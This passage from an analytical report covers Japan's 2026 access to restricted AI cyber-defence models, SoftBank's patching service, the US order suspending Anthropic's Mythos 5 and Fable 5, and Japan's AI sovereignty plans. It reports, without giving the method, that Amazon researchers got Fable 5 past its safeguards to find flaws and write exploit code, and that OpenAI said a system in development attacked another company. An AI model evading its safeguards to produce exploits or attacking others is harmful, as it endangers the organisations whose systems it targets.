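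No results from them had become public by December. A bank has little reason to publish such results, since a count of its flaws would worry customers and a description would help thieves. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the model found any flaws that a Japanese bank's auditors had missed.

When asked whether access to OpenAI's model was as significant as access to Mythos, Katayama avoided ranking them. She thought Mythos probably had some additional functions and would be worth getting later in its own right. She argued that access to OpenAI's model mattered because Japan had not had access to frontier AI until then. She must have meant restricted models, because GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April.

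### How the banks' lessons could reach others

Another reporter asked how the lessons would reach other banks, power companies and hospitals. Katayama said they would spread through suppliers. A company that builds systems for a major bank usually works for other large institutions too, and where those systems have parts in common, it can apply what it learns from one customer to the others. She called the banks' access a possible test case.

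Suppose a supplier maintains payment software for one of the three big banks and sells a version of it to 30 regional banks. The big bank searches the software and finds that it accepts the same transfer instruction twice. The supplier corrects the shared code and sends the patch to all 31 customers, so the regional banks get the fix without needing an account with OpenAI.

This works only for shared code. If the flaw is in a part the supplier wrote for the big bank alone, the regional banks learn little from it. Even with shared code, a contract might forbid the supplier from discussing a weakness in one customer's system with anyone else. The supplier could still send out the patch but might not be able to explain why it was urgent.

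Katayama would not promise the same for other sectors. She said that certain Japanese banks and their private partners already trusted each other, that such relationships did not yet exist elsewhere, and that the contracts were between private parties. A hospital's records supplier, for example, may never have worked for a bank. Katayama also does not supervise hospitals, so another ministry would have to pass on anything useful to hospitals that the banks learned.

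### SoftBank's search of its own systems

SoftBank tried OpenAI's technology on its own systems before selling it. Junichi Miyakawa, head of the group's telecoms company, SoftBank Corp., presented the results at an event in Tokyo on 16 June. The company operates about 1,800 systems and had searched roughly 700 of them, according to SoftBank. It found 10,500 vulnerabilities, an average of 15 per system, and about 4,000 of them were serious enough to need repair soon.

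The search covered the 700 systems whose source code SoftBank manages itself. It excluded the other 1,100, and suppliers presumably hold the code for many of those. A bank that buys most of its software could search a much smaller share of its systems this way.

When SoftBank gave these figures, it was also promoting the new service, which it was selling through SB OAI Japan, its half-owned joint venture with OpenAI. Miyakawa spoke of vulnerabilities, but in a press release the same day SoftBank (2026) called them "potential vulnerabilities" and did not say how many its staff had confirmed. Even if one in five turned out to be harmless, 8,400 real ones would remain, which would still be serious for a company that runs one of Japan's mobile networks.

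SoftBank did not say which model it had used. At another event on 14 July, Miyakawa described a "cyber model" as one with some restrictions relaxed under controlled safety measures, according to SoftBank's *Rebuilding Systems for the AI Era* (2026). That description fits GPT-5.5-Cyber, so SoftBank probably used that model or a similar one.

### Patching as a Service

SoftBank launched Patching as a Service for 3,000 infrastructure companies on 16 June. The intended customers include banks and telecoms companies, according to Kyodo News' *SoftBank to offer AI cybersecurity service with OpenAI* (2026).

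Despite the service's name, SoftBank at first advised on repairs but did not apply the patches, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank and OpenAI launch “Patching as a Service”* (2026). A customer with no programmers to spare would have had a list of its weaknesses but nobody to fix them.

SoftBank (2026) added the missing step when it launched the full service on 14 July. The service now starts by checking the customer's source code for flaws, bad settings and outdated login methods, and where necessary tests whether an attacker could exploit what it finds. It also simulates attacks from outside without relying on the code, which can reveal weaknesses that reading the code would miss. The customer then gets a report that ranks the problems, and specialists advise on how to address them. Finally, the service writes patches, tests them in a simulated copy of the system and installs them.

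SoftBank published comments from three unnamed early customers. A trading company said that checking one of its systems normally took about two months each year, but this time the report arrived two days after the work began. A healthcare company said its fastest previous services had needed two to three weeks. A retailer said the service had flagged a platform shared by several groups of users for not separating their permissions properly.

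The retailer's flaw is the most interesting of the three results. With this kind of flaw, the software runs without crashing but lets the wrong person do something. CyberGym, the benchmark on which OpenAI claimed to beat Mythos, mostly contains other kinds. SoftBank chose which comments to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often the service succeeds, but they suggest that OpenAI's technology can find this kind of flaw in a Japanese company's own software.

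In the first customers' code, SoftBank found an average of about 280 potential vulnerabilities per 10 million lines and rated a quarter of them high-risk. At that rate, it would find about 1,400 in a bank's 50 million lines of code and rate about 350 of them high-risk.

By mid-July, 137 companies had asked for an assessment. Many may have come from the June event, where SoftBank hosted about 200 people from 150 companies. All attendees could apply for a free diagnosis, according to ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026), so the requests don't measure how many companies would pay. SoftBank had not announced a price. It planned to assign about 1,000 people to the service, or one for every three companies if all 3,000 signed up.

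### How long 4,000 repairs might take

SoftBank says it repaired its own systems within a short time, but it has not published how many of the 4,000 urgent flaws it fixed or how fast. If each repair took one engineer two days, including tests to make sure nothing else broke, a hypothetical team of 50 engineers working on nothing else would complete 125 repairs in a five-day week and need 32 weeks for all 4,000. Starting on 16 June 2026, they would finish in late January 2027, and the average urgent flaw would stay open for about 16 weeks. Clearing the full list of 10,500 would take 84 weeks.

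Faster searching hardly helps this team. Cutting a search from two months to two days lets the engineers start about eight weeks earlier, but they still have 32 weeks of work. Searching more often makes the backlog last longer. If new searches turn up 50 urgent flaws every week, the team reduces the backlog by only 75 a week and needs about 53 weeks to clear it. The company is still better off knowing about those flaws, because it can repair the most dangerous ones first.

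AI could also speed up the repairs. If the model drafted and tested each patch, and an engineer needed only half a day to review it, the same 50 people would complete 500 repairs a week and finish in eight weeks. The company might then be limited by how often it can interrupt its systems. It could install all six urgent patches for a typical system in one night of maintenance, but if the system then failed, someone would have to find out which patch caused the failure.

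On 29 May, Katayama and Kwon discussed what would happen if AI wrote and applied patches without human security specialists, and how a company should account for the cost when it no longer pays wages for the work. Kwon's side expected some areas to end up with more jobs. In September, OpenAI wrote that the goal was to fix vulnerabilities faster, not just to find more of them.

### Smaller banks, hospitals and local governments

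On the day of Katayama's press conference, The Next Web warned of a "two-tier security landscape". If OpenAI gives its best defensive models to a few large institutions it can easily vet, smaller banks and financial start-ups may fall further behind.

A big bank's progress can leave a small bank in more danger, even though it adds no flaws to the small bank's software. Thieves who find big banks harder to rob may turn to easier targets. Patches can also reveal flaws to attackers. If a big bank's search leads a supplier to release a patch, a small bank that is slow to install it could be exposed to a flaw that few people previously knew about.

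The FSA's working group, which Katayama called "a Japanese version of Glasswing", includes industry bodies for regional banks and other smaller firms. The comparison overstates what the group offers, because Anthropic gives members of Project Glasswing a model to use, while members of the working group receive only information. A warning can help a small bank install a patch sooner, but it doesn't enable the bank to search its own software for flaws.

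Suppliers can do more for small institutions because they can repair software that many of these institutions share. Some small organisations can also have a security company run OpenAI's models for them. But SoftBank's service is for 3,000 large companies, which are unlikely to include a town hall or a small clinic.

OpenAI addressed the problem on 3 September with Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support. The programme is intended for organisations with few security staff, including water companies, electricity grid operators, local governments, and community and regional banks. After earlier attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use and technical help. Their staff reviewed code and tested patches without interrupting the water supply.

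Japan's regional banks and water utilities are the same kinds of organisation, but OpenAI started with the United States. It said it intended to extend the programme to partner countries "in the coming weeks" but named none, and by early December it had not publicly announced an extension to Japan. It aimed to have the $1 billion used up within six months, by early March 2027, so little might be left for a country that joined late.

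A Japanese utility that applied anyway would have no assurance of success, since OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding, access to a model or any particular timeline. On 10 September, as part of its work with government in the United States, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, the less permissive of its two access levels, at half the usual price. It published no equivalent offer for Japanese cities or prefectures.

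Even if the subsidy reached Japan, it would cover only part of what a small organisation needs. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, so a water company can't use it to hire an engineer. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* noted that many such organisations also need more people who know how to protect their physical equipment. Many small utilities could probably pay for a code review without help, but would have more trouble finding someone who can tell whether a proposed patch would stop the pumps.

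A pilot in OpenAI's American programme deals with some of this by combining access to the models with guided training for a first group of public bodies and water systems. It works through an organisation that already shares threat warnings among American state and local governments. A small Japanese city would probably get more from a similar pilot than from credits alone, because its staff would learn to check the model's findings before changing a system that residents depend on.

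## Dependence on United States permission and Japan's alternatives, June to December 2026

On 2 June 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's offer, Japan gained access to a second restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Ten days later the US government barred all foreigners from using the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic switched that model off for everyone. OpenAI continued to supply Japan, but Japanese officials had seen the US government abruptly cut off an American AI model, which gave them a strong reason to depend less on any one supplier.

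### Access to Mythos

Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, Asia News Network reported. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced the news at 10:45 p.m., a time she had coordinated with Anthropic's own announcement. She would not name the institutions. She said Japan had also put forward other critical sectors in its talks with the United States, and she understood that these were included.

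Katayama treated access as an agreement between two governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised it within about two weeks, and it took three. According to the Financial Services Agency, she imagined the Americans had needed to settle difficult questions about classified information, defence and the Five Eyes allies. She described Anthropic as "a private company, at least in principle", even if the US government was taking the lead.

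The testing had not begun. Katayama said its start was a separate matter, and that the banks' suppliers would have to take part because few banks had written all of their code themselves.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It limited Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale.

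Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

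The US government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the legal basis for an "is-informed letter" that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The department uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a separate regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that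 a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both powers existed before, but Mayer Brown considered this use of them unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bank employee in Osaka who sends Mythos 5 a question gets an answer, but no copy of the model. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over this kind of remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power in June. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

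The order's reach was its most worrying feature for Japan. The military intelligence regulation is aimed at a few hostile countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner. A Japanese bank that had studied the export rules in May would have had little reason to expect this.

The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*, by 新田 and 田邉 (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research, reconstructs the events. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with Bessent and others on 11 June. The next day the government told Anthropic to shut the models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic tried to negotiate, and the letter arrived a few hours later.

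Using Amazon's method, the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the stated reason for the order applied equally to a model that OpenAI was already supplying to Japanese banks.

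The two Daiwa analysts thought politics might explain the difference. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Trump administration since February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The analysts could not tell whether the order was a security decision or retaliation, and noted that the government might have had unpublished information.

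### The effect on Japanese users

Exactly what Japan lost is unclear. Katayama had announced access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the order left all its other models available. Yet on 24 June she told reporters that Mythos was "currently suspended". Japanese users may have been about to move to Mythos 5, or she may have been using the name loosely for the whole family.

The suspension probably did little immediate damage. According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said on 16 June that Japan was still setting up a test environment, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". 新田 and 田邉 reported that large banks had to rethink the procedures they had been building around the model. A bank that already relied on Mythos to check every change to its payment system would have had to delay the changes or release them with a weaker check.

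Katayama was more worried about the three days before the order, when anyone could buy access to Fable 5. Attackers might have used that time, and she wanted to know whether the risk to Japan had risen. Four days after the order, she still had no official explanation from Washington. She said that if the US controlled what information was disclosed, it would be enough for Japan to be treated as well as any other country.

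In the same answer, Katayama compared two unnamed suppliers. "Company A" had suspended its general release, while "Company B" was still testing with Japan under a limited release. Company B was probably OpenAI, and she wanted to speed up the testing. Japan had not waited for Mythos alone, so OpenAI's May offer had become a fallback within a month.

### How the restriction ended

The US government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so a Japanese engineer working for one of them in the United States could use Mythos 5 before a bank in Tokyo could.

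On 30 June the US government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing members, including those abroad. Bessent had told Katayama in June that the service would resume shortly, but neither government published the date it resumed in Japan. By 6 August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) described Japanese banks as working with Anthropic and Google, so their access had probably returned by then.

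In the earlier example of the refund software, the maker took 14 days to write and test its patch. An 18-day cut-off could have left the maker without the model for all of that work.

To get its models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable new models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a broad release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Closer testing may make another sudden order less likely, but it also gives the government more say over when foreign customers receive a new model.

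### Whether the limits reached OpenAI's models

The 12 June order covered only Anthropic's two models, and there is no public record of a similar order to OpenAI. On 24 June, while Mythos was unavailable, Katayama said that OpenAI's offering was "already being provided", according to the Financial Services Agency.

Two days later, it became public that another developer, reportedly OpenAI, was limiting the initial release of its next models at the US government's request. Mayer Brown did not name the company. The developer had shown the models to the government before launch and was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. The government's request was not an export control, and an executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between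 AI developers and the government.

The request concerned new models, and nothing public suggests that it interrupted Japan's use of GPT-5.5, but it could affect Japan's access to later models. OpenAI had said that members of GTAC, its programme for governments, would always receive the latest models. If American partners get each model first, a Japanese ministry may have to wait until the US government is comfortable with a wider release.

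OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Going by GTAC's terms, it should have offered both to Japan's government, but neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly whether it did. The question is pressing because OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

OpenAI said that in July a system it was still developing attacked another company. In September, OpenAI rated a new general model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above its rating for GPT-5.5. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model is Critical if it can either find zero-days in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

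A model with a Critical rating could probably find more of the flaws in a Japanese bank's software than GPT-5.5 could, so Japan would rather have one. But OpenAI and the US government have more reason to hold back a more capable model, which makes Japan less sure of getting it.

### A third American supplier

On 24 June, before Mythos returned, Katayama met Hiroshi Lockheimer, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and announced that Japan's three largest banks could use CodeMender. This Google tool finds vulnerabilities, writes patches and automates the repair. "We can now compare the offerings from all three companies," she told reporters.

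She saw a particular advantage in Google's data centres in Japan, because banks would not have to send their source code abroad, which had been a major concern in the financial sector. She also said that Google's terms ruled out storing customers' data or using it for training, whereas some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage. In November Google offered government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to its AI cyber defence tools. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* lists CodeMender and a security model called Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber.

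Having three suppliers helps a bank if one has a technical failure, raises its prices or quarrels with the White House, but it helps much less against a rule that covers all American developers. Suppose, for illustration, that in any given week each supplier has a 2% chance of being unavailable for reasons of its own, and a US order has a 0.2% chance of cutting off every foreign customer. A bank with one supplier has about a 2.2% chance of being without a model that week. With three suppliers the chance falls to about 0.2%, nearly all of it from the US order. Running a model on the bank's own computers would lower that figure, which a fourth American supplier would hardly change.

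A data centre in Japan does not remove this risk either, because it only affects where the code is sent, and the order of 12 June depended on the user's nationality.

### The revised AI Basic Plan

Japan's government set out its own plans on 19 June, a week after the order, in a draft revision of its national AI strategy. The cabinet had adopted the first version only in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026), officials were seeking public comments and hoped for cabinet approval in July. The draft assigns work to more than a dozen ministries and agencies, so officials had probably been writing it since well before the order.

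The Cabinet Office's draft *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) sets a goal of "open 'AI Sovereignty'", under which Japan should avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company, so that it can choose and run trustworthy AI whenever it needs to. The draft also says that in government, defence and critical infrastructure, Japan should have more control over its computing power, data and applications, and be able to keep operating if foreign supply is interrupted.

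Officials call the other half of the goal "strategic indispensability", meaning that other countries should need Japan too. Japanese companies supply materials and equipment for making the computer chips that American AI developers rely on. This gives Tokyo some bargaining power, but using it in a dispute over one AI model could do Japan more harm than the model would do it good.

The government focused mainly on AI for particular industries and on robots and other machines, where Japan has good factory data, and did not propose to build a Japanese rival to Mythos. 新田 and 田邉 had noticed a similar emphasis in the December 2025 plan and understood it as a way to concentrate resources, since Japan was behind the United States and China in general-purpose models. But they argued that the government should now reconsider how to develop or secure the most advanced of these models.

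On cybersecurity, the draft continues Project YATA-Shield and adds detail. The government would use high-performance AI to inspect critical systems across all ministries. Japan AISI would evaluate the cyber abilities of AI models and hire more technical staff. Officials also plan to develop Japanese technology for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

These aims conflict in the short term. The inspections need the best models available, which in 2026 were American. Until the domestic technology exists, a government that follows the plan will depend more on foreign suppliers in the systems where it wants more control.

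### Japanese models

The Digital Agency had already begun to reduce its dependence for office work. Its AI tool, Gennai, serves about 180,000 government employees. The draft plan presents Gennai as an example of AI sovereignty because the agency can change the model behind it.

If staff in the agency's blind trial like a Japanese model about as much as OpenAI's, the government could switch to it during a cut-off without much disruption. But preferring one model's meeting summary doesn't show which model can find a flaw in a pension system, so the agency would need to test that separately.

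Japanese companies were also working on security models. While the American order was in force, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI presented a model as an alternative to Mythos and Fable, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). The Beijing company 360 Security did the same. These launches show that the companies saw a market, but not that their models find as many flaws as Mythos and Fable.

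On 16 November the telecoms group NTT announced its own AI for finding software vulnerabilities. News On Japan's *NTT Develops Proprietary AI to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* reports that companies usually have to send out their source code for this kind of analysis, and that NTT promises to do the analysis securely. A supplier that kept the code inside the customer's own network could win over ministries that won't show their software to outsiders, even if its model found somewhat fewer flaws.

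### The request for early warnings

In November, as cyberattacks on Japan increased, the government also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, iTnews reported. Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service, reported on 5 November that Japan wanted US technology companies to share flaws they had not yet made public.

The next day the government announced its emergency package, which includes "AI and cyber rescue teams", according to the Associated Press. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) put the package at $63 million and described a team that will use AI to test for vulnerabilities. That sum is useful for testing but very small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

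Vulnerability data can help organizations that cannot run a model themselves. Suppose an American AI company finds that anyone can log in to a popular office router without a password, and the router's maker needs three weeks to write a patch. If the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) hears about the flaw on the first day, it can tell ministries to turn off remote login and look for signs of intruders. Even a small town hall that could never run GPT-5.5-Cyber could follow that advice.

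But the warning can only cover software that the American company has examined. It would miss the flaw in the hypothetical ministry's farm subsidy system, so the ministry would still need a model to search that code.

Early warnings also carry a risk, because an intruder who stole a list of unpatched flaws from the NCO could use it against organisations worldwide. Given the reported Chinese break-in of 2020, American companies would have good reason to ask how Japan planned to protect such a list. The makers of the software might object too, since researchers normally report a flaw privately and keep it secret until a patch is ready.

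The executive order of 2 June created a similar arrangement for the United States, a clearinghouse through which federal agencies deal with vulnerabilities, and Anthropic promised to take part. Japan was therefore asking for information that American officials might already be receiving. If Japan gets that information, it will still depend on the same companies, and probably on Washington's consent. But it would keep any warnings it had already received, even if it suddenly lost access to a model.

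### Alliance ties or independence

In May, in the interview carried by Adnkronos, Masaaki Taira had already called for the prime minister's office to work with the White House. Katayama still held a similar view after the June order. On 24 June she said Japan was moving about as fast as the United States, while Europe seemed to be hesitating. She expected the two countries to lead a wider arrangement within the G7 to protect finance and other sensitive sectors.

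Japan's experience partly supports them. Good relations with Washington helped Japan join the first large group of foreign Mythos users, and Katayama could ask Bessent directly when the service would return. But those relations did not protect Japan from the order, which applied to an ally's banks just as it did to other foreign users.

Dependence on a foreign supplier is also less dangerous here than in many other areas, such as electricity, because a bank that loses access to a model that finds vulnerabilities keeps the repairs it has already made. It loses future searches and help with unfinished patches, which is serious during an attack but bearable for a few weeks at most other times. Japan therefore has good reason to use the best foreign models as much as possible while they are available.

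新田 and 田邉 gave the fullest argument for more independence. They thought the June order would most likely be an isolated case, but could not rule out wider controls on American models. They urged companies to include losing access to a model for political reasons in their emergency plans, use models from several suppliers and prepare a procedure for switching between them. For the most confidential work, they suggested models that a company can run on its own machines or in a private cloud. They also cited Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who wanted to treat the order as a reason to invest more in his country's AI industry.

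An open model, which anyone can download, offers much of this control without the cost of building a model. Nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry already has, and the ministry's code never has to leave its own network. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report are mildly encouraging about the quality of open models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduced the one exploit. However, these were easy cases, and Anthropic wanted to show that they were. Katayama was wary of open models made in China and said Japan would need to consider the risk of misuse.

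The main weakness of the independent route is that attackers will not limit themselves to Japanese or open models. If a ministry searches its software only with a weaker model, an attacker with a stronger one may find flaws the ministry missed. For now, a local model makes more sense as a second tool than as a replacement. It can handle code too secret to send to a supplier and keep searches going if the supplier's model is cut off.

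A ministry could measure how much protection a local model gives it against a cut-off by running the American and local models on the same system. If the American model found 40 real flaws and the local one found 25 of them, the ministry would know roughly what it would lose in a cut-off, and could decide whether finding the other 15 justified spending more on a Japanese model.
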